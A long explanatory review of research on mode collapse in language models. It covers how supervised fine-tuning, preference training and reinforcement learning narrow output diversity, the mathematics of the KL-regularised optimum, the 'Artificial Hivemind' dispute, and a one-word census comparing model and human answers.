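Janus repeatedly sent the model the question "Are bugs real?" at a temperature of 1. The model nearly always answered that there is no one answer, and it gave many of the tokens a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the original GPT-3 model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. The distribution from text-davinci-002 was much flatter when the prompt was formatted as a Python session, so the model could still vary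 its numbers under some prompts.

Raising the temperature didn't restore the lost variety. At 1.4 the answers about bugs barely changed, and at 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense. The temperature formula shows how this can happen. Suppose one token has 99% of the probability, ten sensible alternatives share 0.5%, and 50,000 nonsensical ones share the other 0.5%. A temperature of 2 raises the sensible alternatives' share to only about 1.3% and the nonsensical tokens' share to 93%.

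Janus also edited the answer about bugs partway through and had the model continue from there. The model usually incorporated the change but still ended with almost the same sentence. *Mysteries of mode collapse* calls such endings attractors. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, told an anecdote about an attractor in story writing. OpenAI had accidentally trained a model too hard towards positive sentiment, and the model eventually turned any story it was given into a wedding party.

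After the correction about RLHF, OpenAI said it had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had given the top score. Others tried the random-number prompt on text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, and the preference for 97 was gone. Severe mode collapse can therefore occur after supervised fine-tuning, and RLHF doesn't always produce the same collapse. OpenAI did not specify how it had trained the models that wrote the top-scoring outputs, so RLHF may still have influenced text-davinci-002 indirectly.

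### Later work and the question about other genres

OpenAI withdrew davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003 on 4 January 2024, so nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment exactly. In a 2026 follow-up with a different design, Hamilton and Mimno gave four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute, five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, and 51.2% contained "lighthouse".

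Counting words avoids the ambiguity of the topic count, because these percentages rise only when more stories repeat the same words. Hamilton and Mimno also sampled each prompt many times, so their results are much better evidence of dominance than the 2024 experiment's. But they did not ask for particular authors, so they did not retest whether a model can write as someone else when prompted to.

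Hamilton ends the 2024 paper by asking whether mode collapse also affects conversations and non-fiction. The answers about bugs were already an example outside fiction. Conversations need a different test, because BERTopic normally assigns a whole text to one topic, while a conversation has at least two speakers. If a model wrote a thousand conversations, each on a different subject, and gave every speaker the same voice, BERTopic could class them all as outliers, and Hamilton's method would count that as variety.

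## How each stage of training narrows the distribution

Hamilton's three models differed in several ways at once, so his experiment couldn't show which stage of training had made their stories alike. Part of preference training's effect follows from the mathematics of its objective. Researchers have compared all the stages by measuring the same model after each one.

### The distribution that preference training aims for

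If a developer trained a model for reward alone, it could drift towards strange texts that the reward model happens to overrate. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood after SFT. For a given prompt, training searches for the distribution π with the highest value of

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ p_ref)

Here r(y) is the reward for output y, p_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, and β is the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ p_ref) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / p_ref(y)), is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

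To find the best π, define a distribution q that multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

q(y) = p_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(q(y) / p_ref(y)) + β ln Z. If we put this into the objective, p_ref cancels and leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ q)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is highest when π equals q. So the optimum is q, the reference distribution tilted towards high rewards. DPO has the same optimum. For any two outputs a and b,

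π(a) / π(b) = p_ref(a) / p_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

Suppose the reference model gives the sentimental storyteller and the trade-union pamphleteer equal weight, and no text could come from both. The reward model scores every story by the storyteller 0.2 higher than the pamphleteer's. With β at 0.05, the exponent is 0.2/0.05 = 4, and exp(4) is about 55, so the storyteller gets 98% of the weight and the pamphleteer 2%. Doubling the reward gap squares the odds, which leaves the pamphleteer with about one story in 3,000.

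Because the gap is the same for all their stories, training doesn't change the relative probabilities of stories by the same author. In this idealised case the result is the same as for pure updating in the persona selection model: one author dominates, but the outputs don't become repetitive or unresponsive. The optimum is different for each prompt, so if a user asks for the pamphleteer's story, a reward model that rewards following instructions may score the pamphleteer higher, and training then shifts probability towards the pamphleteer instead.

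### Why the optimum often has a single peak

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every option some probability, the optimum does too, and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025). They show that common settings tend to specify an optimum with a single peak, so even a training run that reaches that optimum ends with little variety.

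The disagreement is mostly about what counts as collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a low β, and at that value the reward gap of 0.2 makes the odds against the pamphleteer about 10⁸⁷ to 1. Nobody will ever sample one of his stories, even though his probability is still above zero.

A single peak can also appear when the rewards are equal, as in mathematics, where every correct answer often gets the same score. Suppose the reference model gives one correct solution a probability of 9%, another 1%, and wrong answers the other 90%. Training with a weak penalty removes the wrong answers and leaves the two correct solutions with 90% and 10%. The ratio between them is still nine to one, and no choice of β will change it. The rarer solution has become more likely, but the more common one now dominates the distribution.

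GX-Chen and colleagues find that reversing the divergence, by swapping π and p_ref inside it, changes the optimum but doesn't reliably make it cover the good answers. Many researchers had expected the reversal to preserve more of them. The strength of the penalty and the size of the reward differences relative to the reference probabilities matter more. They propose giving extra reward to outputs that are good but rare. In the example with two solutions and a β of 0.05, adding 0.05 × ln 9, or about 0.11, to the rarer solution's reward would make the two equally likely. They report that the method improved quality and diversity in language models and in models that design molecules. It can help an unusual story only if the reward model already rates that story as good.

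The reward term, not the penalty, narrows the distribution. With β at zero, the objective is highest when all the probability is on a top-scoring output, even if its score is only slightly higher than the others. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this argument and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. Probabilities would then be proportional to rewards, so two outcomes with rewards of 1.0 and 0.8 would get 56% and 44%.

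### Raters who favour familiar text

So far the reward has been a given. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human ratings contain a typicality bias, a preference for familiar text regardless of how good it is. They base this on findings in psychology that people like what they have met before and tend to believe text that is easy to read. In their model, the reward for an answer is

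r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln p_ref(y)

plus a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so makes no difference. Here r_true is the answer's real quality, and α is the strength of the bias. They take p_ref from a base model, since a base model gives more probability to the sort of text it has often met. Putting this reward into the optimum gives

π(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y) / β), with γ = 1 + α / β

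If several stories are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so the optimum among them is the reference distribution raised to the power γ and rescaled. This is like lowering the temperature, except that it acts on whole texts instead of single tokens.

Suppose that α equals β, so the power is 2, and that the reference model gives the storyteller a weight of 0.90, a satirist 0.08 and the pamphleteer 0.02. After squaring, an author with weight w has a new weight proportional to

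w² × Σ P(y | a)²

where the sum is over that author's texts and measures how concentrated they are. If no two authors share a text and the sum is the same for each author, only w² matters. The squares are 0.81, 0.0064 and 0.0004, which rescale to the third column of the table.

| Author | Before | After, equal spread | After, if the pamphleteer has only 10 stories and the others have 1,000 each |
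|---|---|---|---|
| Storyteller | 0.90 | 0.992 | 0.946 |
| Satirist | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Pamphleteer | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.047 |

In the last column, any one author's stories are all equally likely, but the pamphleteer has so few that each is fairly probable, and his share more than doubles. Typicality bias therefore favours formulaic authors as well as common ones. It also favours text that several authors might have written, because their contributions to its probability are added before squaring. If some of an author's stories are likelier than others, squaring also concentrates that author's output on the likelier ones, so stories repeat more often as the favoured authors become more dominant.

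*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both answers in a pair had the same correctness rating. The answer to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both ±0.07.

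This is good evidence that raters lean towards probable text, although some of the effect could be due to real quality. Of two equally correct answers, the clearer one may be both more probable and more helpful. The estimates are a poor guide to how strong the sharpening is, because they use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. With the ratings as the reward and β set to 0.05, putting 0.57 straight into the formula gives a power of about 12. Dividing 0.57 by 400 first, for a short story of 400 tokens, gives a power of about 1.03, which would hardly change the authors' weights. Real reward models have their own scales, so neither figure is an estimate for an actual system.

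### One base model, three lines of training

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the effect of each stage on OLMo 3, whose developer publishes the model at every step. They compared 13 versions with 7 billion parameters, all descended from one base model:

- The Think line reasons at length before it answers. Its SFT used about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
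- The Instruct line answers directly. Its SFT used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
- The RL-Zero line consists of six models that skip SFT and DPO and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

After SFT, the Think and Instruct lines both went through DPO and then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. They removed the reasoning and measured the mean pairwise cosine distance between the final answers. The table gives the change in this distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's value. The rows for stories and for PRISM, a set of questions about values and contested topics, come from the study's single-task results, and some are off by a point because of rounding.

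| Tasks | Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Average of all 15 | Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Stories | Think | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37% |
| Stories | Instruct | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |
| PRISM | Think | −75 | −3 | 0 | 22% |
| PRISM | Instruct | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |

On average, DPO reduced diversity much more in the Instruct line than in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues explain that Think had already lost so much diversity in SFT that little remained for DPO to remove. But the large average loss from DPO comes mostly from tasks such as summarising and reasoning. On stories and on PRISM, where a loss of perspectives would matter most, SFT caused more than three quarters of the drop in diversity in both lines.

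SFT can narrow the distribution without any reward, because a model that trains on millions of answers from two similar sources learns to reproduce that narrow mixture. Because the Instruct line used a wider range of sources, it lost less diversity during SFT, but it lost more in later stages, and the two lines ended up almost equally diverse.

The Instruct line started its SFT from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. Its SFT raised the average from 38% of the base value to 62%, so further training can undo some of the narrowing. The lost variety may still have been latent in the model, or the new examples may have supplied new variety.

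### Why reinforcement learning kept so much variety

The six RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, even though the formulas would suggest severe collapse because OLMo's reinforcement learning has no KL penalty.

The formulas describe models trained to the optimum, and these models were far from it. They solved only 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test, compared with 93% for the finished Think model. Their rewards also had little to do with stories. They had kept the base model's variety, but their stories were no better. GPT-4.1-mini, used as a judge, preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

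Reinforcement learning narrowed the answers on some tasks. In the Instruct line it removed 37% of the base value on GSM8K, the largest loss from any single stage except SFT. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, three of the six RL-Zero models lost between 44% and 51%. The average of 93% therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless. None of these models went through RLHF with a reward model of human preferences, and GPT models judged some of the preference pairs for Instruct, so the study doesn't directly test typicality bias in human raters.

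### Removed errors and real narrowing

Some of the diversity in the base model's answers comes from the many wrong ones, so training can reduce diversity just by removing errors. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among only the correct answers on six tasks where a program can check the answer. For example, if diversity falls by 0.10 overall and by 0.06 among correct answers, 60% of the loss is real narrowing and the rest comes from removing errors.

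Real narrowing accounted for 83% of the loss on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow formatting instructions, and for 57% to 64% in mathematics. It accounted for 38% on one programming test and less than 10% on another, though a comparison of the programs' structure showed that correct solutions had also become more alike.

Stories have no correct answer, so their loss of diversity cannot be split this way. Some of the loss was probably an improvement, since the judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. In the Think line, the stories became more similar (the distance between them fell from 0.54 to 0.20) while their wording became more varied (its score rose from 0.23 to 0.80). The base model's low wording score could mean that its stories got stuck in loops, a common fault at low temperatures, and these broken stories may have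 made its output look more diverse.

The 78% fall on PRISM is ambiguous in the same way. The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different answers out of 16, fell from 4.6 to 1.6, but it uses the same embeddings as the cosine distance and so isn't independent evidence. Karouzos and colleagues also had a classifier judge whether pairs of answers implied or contradicted each other, with scores above 1 meaning that contradictions outweighed agreement. The base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers had become much more alike in their embeddings but still contradicted one another nearly as often as the base model's. These contradictions could be differences of stance or incoherence, and Karouzos and colleagues say they can't tell which. They also note that a model could lose viewpoints while its outputs stay widely spread, or keep the viewpoints that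 matter despite losing most of the spread.

The results come from one family of fairly small models. Every version ran at a temperature of 0.6 for a fair comparison, but the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0, so its full range may be wider than the results show. The loss also occurs in models other than OLMo. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares base models from several families with their official instruction-tuned versions on stories that begin "Once upon a time". It labels the content of each story and computes the entropy of the labels. Entropy was much lower in the tuned models, even when they were prompted to brainstorm first or to write several different stories at once. In most cases, it was even lower in larger tuned models.

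Karouzos and colleagues' data don't fully support their conclusion that variety can't be recovered when the model is used. They say that making the Think models answer without reasoning didn't restore it, but in their results this change roughly doubled the final model's diversity on three summarising tasks. Quality fell sharply on at least one of those tasks, so the extra variety may have been errors. They tried only this one intervention, and *Verbalized Sampling* reports recovering some variety with a different kind of prompt.

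### What was already in the base model

Fortier and colleagues dispute that SFT creates the narrowing. They first measured how similar a model's answers were after each stage of training, using 100 open-ended questions with 50 answers to each. They tested two sizes of OLMo 3 and two of Tülu 3, which are assistants built on Llama 3.1. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the mean cosine similarity between answers was 0.79 after SFT, 0.82 after DPO and 0.83 after reinforcement learning. In the smaller Tülu 3, it rose from 0.71 to 0.80 to 0.81. The questions with the most uniform answers after SFT nearly always had the most uniform answers at the later stages too. These results agree with Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that most of the uniformity is there by the end of SFT. However, Fortier and colleagues left out base models because they don't reliably answer questions, so these figures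 don't measure how much SFT added.

In their experiments on metaphors, they first found which images the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 favoured, then repeated the fine-tuning with one extra example per topic. When the extra example used the favourite image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the new metaphors, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12%. The food images for the other topics failed just as the sandwich did. The effect of an example depended on how likely the model already was to produce its image.

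They also tried to bring out the same behaviour without fine-tuning. They gave three base models, which had never been trained as assistants, the prompt "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", and the continuations varied, with images from rubber bands to worms. Adding the assistant-like phrase "Sure! Happy to help." before the prompt narrowed the output. Llama 3.1 then compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 called it a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs.

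The mixture account predicts this for a prompt that sounds like an assistant, but other prompts had similar effects. When given three well-known metaphors as examples, Llama 3.1 also produced a river or a thief 99% of the time. That fell to 29% when the three examples were less conventional, with the rest spread over 26 other images. Base models seem to have several narrow patterns, and the prompt affects which one appears.

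This makes it harder to say that SFT simply reveals the base model's preference. OLMo 3's base model favoured the metaphor of time as a thief, but the sample answers that Fortier and colleagues print from its fine-tuned versions all describe time as a river. If a base model has several latent preferences, the training data could still determine which one becomes dominant.

The two studies also used very different amounts of data. In Fortier and colleagues' small set, five to seven copies were enough to plant the sandwich. The Think line trained on 2.3 million examples from two models, so any habit those models shared could occur thousands of times. A real training set may therefore plant many new patterns even if a single example can't plant one. Fortier and colleagues acknowledge they didn't test changes to the data as a whole.

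### The branching factor

Yang and Holtzman (2025), in *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon*, looked at the choice of each token instead of comparing finished answers. Their branching factor is

B = exp(average entropy per token)

with entropy in natural units instead of bits. This is the effective number of tokens that the model chooses among at each step. For Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, B was about 12 in the base model and 1.2 in the version trained as an assistant. Training as an assistant affected it more than the model's size, its generation or the amount of detail in the prompt.

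A branching factor of 1.2 over 400 tokens still allows about 5 × 10³¹ equally likely texts, though most of these could be rewordings of one story. Conversely, a model with a low branching factor could still write as many different authors, if it chose the author in the first few words and had little freedom afterwards. Yang and Holtzman also applied a top-p of 0.9 before computing the entropy, which removes some of the unlikely tokens with which a rare author might begin. So the branching factor mainly measures how tightly the earlier words of a text constrain the later ones.

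The branching factor usually fell further as the text went on. When Yang and Holtzman gave base models openings typical of an assistant, it fell faster than after the models' own openings. They conclude that training mostly steers the model towards opening words such as "Sure", which lead to predictable continuations that the base model could already produce. This fits the result with "Sure! Happy to help." and extends it to text other than metaphors.

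### Selecting an author or removing the others

These experiments are good evidence that the assistant's narrow voice exists in the base model before anyone trains for it, but they don't show that the other voices remain after that training.

The mathematics doesn't settle this either, because it treats the probabilities for each prompt separately. Under that assumption, the optimum never gives the pamphleteer a probability of exactly zero, and a constant reward gap leaves his own stories untouched. Real training changes weights that the network uses for every prompt, so practice at one kind of answer can alter how the model responds to a request for another. The persona leakage that Marks and colleagues describe would be an example.

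The Instruct line regained 24 points of diversity when it trained on broader data, which is the best sign in the stage-by-stage results that the earlier voices survived. But the recovery took another 2.2 million examples, so it is weak evidence that those voices had only been dormant. It also doesn't show whether an ordinary user could have brought them back with a prompt.

The subtitle of *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) distinguishes "default collapse" from "the loss of in-context steerability", which roughly correspond to dominance and unresponsiveness. The measurements of OLMo 3 and the branching factor concern the default. They suggest that training selects one kind of answer for an ordinary prompt, mostly during SFT, and reduces the variety of answers within that kind. To show that training had also removed authors, researchers would have to name an author in the prompt and compare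 the base model's attempts to write as that author with its attempts after each stage of training.

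## Diversity measured across model generations

Unlike with OLMo 3, outsiders can query only the finished releases of most assistants, so they compare old releases with new ones, as Hamilton did. Larger comparisons now cover dozens of models from 2023 to 2026. Some measure how varied each model's outputs are, and others measure how much the models resemble one another. A change in one doesn't imply a change in the other.

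### Variety within a model and between models

Suppose ten models each write the same lighthouse story every time, but each model's story is different from the others'. Their within-model diversity is zero, but a user who asks all ten gets ten stories. Now suppose all ten models draw at random from the same ten stories. Each model's output is varied, but a user can expect no more variety from asking a second model than from asking the first one again.

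The average distance between the answers of two models mixes these two properties. Scale every embedding to length one, and let mᵢ be the average embedding of model i's answers to a prompt. The expected cosine distance between two independent answers from model i is then Wᵢ = 1 − |mᵢ|², a measure of its within-model diversity. For one answer from model i and one from model j, the expected distance is

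E[dᵢⱼ] = 1 − mᵢ · mⱼ = (Wᵢ + Wⱼ) / 2 + |mᵢ − mⱼ|² / 2

The first term is the average within-model diversity of the two models, which is zero when each model repeats its own story. The second term depends on how far apart their average answers are, and it is zero when all the models share the same ten stories. If the distance between models falls, each model may have become more repetitive, their average answers may have moved closer together, or both. Researchers need at least two answers to each prompt from every model to find out which happened.

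### The "Artificial Hivemind"

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected enough answers to measure both. They extracted 26,070 open-ended queries from a public log of real chatbot conversations and chose 100 representative ones. Each model answered every query 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. The main comparison covers 25 models.

Within a single model, the average cosine similarity between answers to the same query was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Rewording the query made little difference. In a test with 30 queries and 42 models, similarity averaged 0.82 between answers to the same wording and 0.78 between answers to the original and answers to a paraphrase. Answers to very open queries were only slightly more varied. Similarity averaged 0.80 for queries that at least one annotator thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.84 for the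 others.

To compare models, Jiang and colleagues pooled all 1,250 answers to a query, picked out the 50 most similar and counted how many models had produced them. The average was about eight. In their best-known example, the prompt was "Write a metaphor involving time", and they described two groups of answers, one calling time a river and the other a weaver.

They also looked at reward models, which could help explain the convergence. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models' scores correlated less with the average rating among answers of similar quality. If a reward model gives different scores to two stories that people like equally, preference training will favour one of them for no good reason. But a correlation usually falls when the range of values shrinks, even if the scores are as accurate as before, so this is weak evidence that reward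 models have a special problem with equally good answers.

### The dispute over the evidence

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, challenged the two groups, the baseline for the similarity scores and the conclusion about remedies. They reanalysed answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models, and collected answers from 15 newer models.

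A language model labelled what each answer compared time to. The table gives the share of answers that contained each image. An answer with several images counts under each of them.

| Image for time | 43 original models | 15 newer models |
|---|---|---|
| River | 90.2% | 80.5% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 4.5% | 16.4% |
| Weaver | 3.3% | 13.6% |

The weaver was too rare in the original answers to count as a second main group. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the pattern as one dominant image with a heavy tail of others, but much of that tail came from answers that offered several metaphors. Of the 617 new answers that settled on one metaphor, 85% used the river, and the effective number of images was only 1.86. The original description was therefore wrong, but the answers were even more concentrated than two equal groups would have been. Time was also a favourable example, because its answers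 were among the least diverse in a test of 12 topics that included love, travel and food.

The dispute over the baseline affects every study that uses embeddings. Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those for answers to different queries, which have a median of about 0.11. Any two answers that stay on topic will easily exceed that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers to the same query that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original data, 61% of all pairs of answers to the same query exceeded 0.8 with a sampling method meant to increase variety.

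Schaeffer and colleagues accept the remaining gap, a factor of two to three, as a real effect. But it doesn't show that models repeat ideas more often than people do, because their baseline excludes every pair of answers with the same idea, and any group of people would produce some of those pairs. Comparing models with people would require human answers to the same queries, which neither team has. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

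The count of eight models has a similar problem. The 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers would come from about 22 models if similarity didn't depend on which model wrote an answer, and from only one if each model's answers resembled only each other. Eight lies between these extremes, but nobody has measured what the count would be for 25 writers known to be different.

As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which removes tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one and is supposed to allow more variety at high temperatures. It changed little, and they called for solutions in training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one sampling method's failure is not evidence about other methods, and that the original study did not test any changes to training. They also reanalysed the human ratings published by min-p's inventors and found no evidence that it increases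 diversity.

They then reworded the metaphor prompt in five ways, and each rewording generally spread the embeddings out. The most effective one told the model that it was a poet known for startling images. Under the two strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify. However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, and the share of answers that the model couldn't classify doubled to around 40%. So rewording the prompt clearly made the most common idea less dominant, but it may not have added many ideas.

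Jiang and colleagues don't appear to have published a direct reply, but they posted a revised version of their paper on 6 October 2026. In it, they call the weaver group secondary, acknowledge that embeddings may miss some creative variation, and leave the cause of the convergence open. Their plans for further work include sampling methods as well as changes to training. It is unclear whether the critique prompted any of this.

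### Distances between providers, 2023 to 2026

The dispute is about how similar models are at one time. A trend can be informative even if nobody knows what level of similarity is normal, as long as the measure means the same thing for old and new models. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) looked for a trend across 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026.

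Patel and colleagues used the 100 queries from *Artificial Hivemind* and the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that asks for original uses of an everyday object, such as a shoe or a hammer. They included ten objects, and each model answered each prompt once. The models came out in 27 different months, which they divided chronologically into nine groups of three. Within each group, they measured the cosine distance between answers from different providers, and they fitted a straight line across the groups.

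| Prompts | Earliest group | Latest group | Slope per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate uses | about 0.50 | below 0.40 | −0.0139 |
| Open-ended queries | about 0.34 | just above 0.32 | −0.0017 |

Some providers release many more models than others, so Patel and colleagues repeated the calculation 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per provider in each group. Both slopes were negative every time, so the direction of the trend doesn't depend on which model represents a provider. It could still depend on the choice of prompts, especially for a task with only ten objects. The earliest groups also have the most influence on the line, though they contain few models.

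Each model gave only one answer per prompt, so the result, like Hamilton's, can't show whether any model's own tail shrank. The fall in distance could come from either term of the equation.

The decline on alternate uses was much larger, perhaps partly because of format. Patel and colleagues embedded each list of uses as one text, so newer models' lists could be closer together only because their length and layout are more alike. They recommend that later studies control for length and examine structure. On the open-ended queries, where formats were more mixed, the decline was only about 0.01 to 0.02 over more than three years.

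### The one-word census

One-word answers avoid the problems of embeddings because two answers either match or don't. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", and ran each prompt eight times at a requested temperature of 1. The models range from GPT-3.5 to releases from the autumn of 2026.

The census scores each answer by its surprisal, but under the pooled answers of all the other models, not under the model's own probabilities. For an answer a,

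s(a) = −log₂ [(c(a) + 1) / (N + V)]

where c(a) is how often the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of their answers in the category, and V is the number of distinct answers that anyone gave. Adding 1 keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers.

For the prompt "Pick a word", the models gave 816 valid answers with 122 distinct words. "Serendipity" accounted for 372 of them, or 46%, and "lantern" for 24. Suppose one of the models answered "serendipity" seven times and "lantern" once. The other models then gave 808 answers, including 365 of "serendipity" and 23 of "lantern", so

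serendipity: −log₂ (366 / 930) = 1.35 bits

lantern: −log₂ (24 / 930) = 5.28 bits

The model's average for this prompt is 1.84 bits. A word that no other model gave would score 9.86 bits.

In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer had at least 80% of the total. Oak had 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. When models didn't give the favourite, they mostly agreed on a second choice: mustard had 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. Word frequency alone doesn't explain this agreement. The favourite had 63% of the answers on average, but would have had 12% if the models had picked from the same candidates in proportion to each word's frequency in English. Oak also led 95% of the answers when Parikh left out the instruction to use one word, so that instruction didn't create the favourites. Leaving it out did change how the models ranked against one another, with a correlation of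 only 0.58 between the two versions.

The overall scores run from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small open model. Of Phi-4's answers, 32% came from no other model. Parikh checked 22 of these by hand and found 15 valid, such as "chrysanthemum". Most of the others didn't belong to the category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. A high score can therefore come from unusual choices or from mistakes, as can high surprisal in longer texts.

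### How people answer

The census compares the models' answers with people's, which *Artificial Hivemind* does not do. Around 2004, psychologists asked American undergraduates to list members of various categories, 20 of which match categories in the census. Parikh used each student's first answer. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. For trees, 31% of the students listed oak first. For fruits, 14% listed orange first, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were orange.

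These figures pool eight answers from each model, so they mix variety within models with variety between them. Counting each model once, by its most frequent answer, removes the variety within models. Counted this way, models differed from one another much less than students did. In the 14 categories with full human data, the most common answer came from 75% of the models and 34% of the students, and the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for students.

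The comparison isn't a matched experiment, because the students listed as many examples as they could, whereas the models had to give one word. Six categories were also worded differently, so Parikh asked 44 models again with the original wording. The students attended American universities and so shared a background. When asked for a country, 66% of them named the United States, while the models' answers were spread over Japan, France, Canada and others. A wider group of people would probably have given more varied answers, which would make the gap larger.

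### The census by stage of training

Parikh also ran the prompts on open models at successive stages of training. The table gives the average surprisal, in bits, relative to the answers of the 105 census models.

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

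SFT made the largest difference in all three, as it did for stories in Karouzos and colleagues' study. The entropy of each model's own answers also fell most at that stage, so the models became more conventional and less varied at the same time.

Part of this drop occurs only because the model learns to answer the question. To exclude this effect, Parikh looked at the probabilities that the base models gave to about six popular answers in each category. These models ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% by chance. In the largest OLMo model, SFT left that figure at 68% but raised the favourite's share of these answers' total probability from 44% to 58%. This supports Fortier and colleagues' view that fine-tuning amplifies preferences from pretraining.

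"Serendipity" is an exception. The base version of the largest OLMo model never gave it in 199 attempts at "Pick a word". After SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%, and the later stages reduced it to 7% and then 2%. The SFT data contain a simulated tool that returns random words, and it returned "serendipity" most often. Parikh presents this as a correlation, not a proven cause. The result suggests that fine-tuning can add a new favourite answer as well as strengthen an existing one.

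### The trend within each lineage

Parikh put 58 models from six providers in release order and correlated each model's position with its surprisal score, after removing each provider's average. The correlation was −0.27 (p = 0.042), so newer models tended to give more conventional answers.

But providers don't release the same sizes of model in the same order. Google's series in the census, for example, starts with a large model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ends with smaller Flash models. When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and large with large, the correlation weakened to −0.12 (p = 0.42), which is indistinguishable from no trend. Individual providers differ widely from this average.

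| Lineage | Correlation with release order, within a size tier |
|---|---|
| GPT | −0.47 |
| Gemini Flash models | −0.89 |
| Grok | −0.60 |
| Qwen, large models | −0.70 |
| Claude, large models | +0.40 |

Four of the six lineages became more conventional. DeepSeek's scores showed no clear trend. Claude's scores fell to the lowest in the census with Opus 4.5, at 1.00, and then rose in some of the fifth-generation models, to 1.76 for Fable 5 and 1.98 for Sonnet 5.5. Others stayed low, such as Sonnet 5 at 1.19 and Opus 5.5 at 1.35. Without Claude, the correlation within tiers is −0.40 (p = 0.014), but Parikh warns that he chose this exclusion after seeing the data.

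Later training can move a model's score in either direction. DeepSeek's V3-0324 scored 1.61 and its V3.2 scored 3.23, although both descend from the same base model. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in 7. A provider's newer models are therefore not necessarily more conventional than its older ones.

### Ignored settings and hidden reasoning

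A fair comparison between generations requires the old and new models to run under the same conditions. Parikh tested whether they did by repeating the census at a requested temperature of 0, which should make a model choose its most likely token every time. Of the 105 models, 58 became more uniform. The other 47 varied as much as before, so their providers were evidently ignoring the setting. Those 47 included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards.

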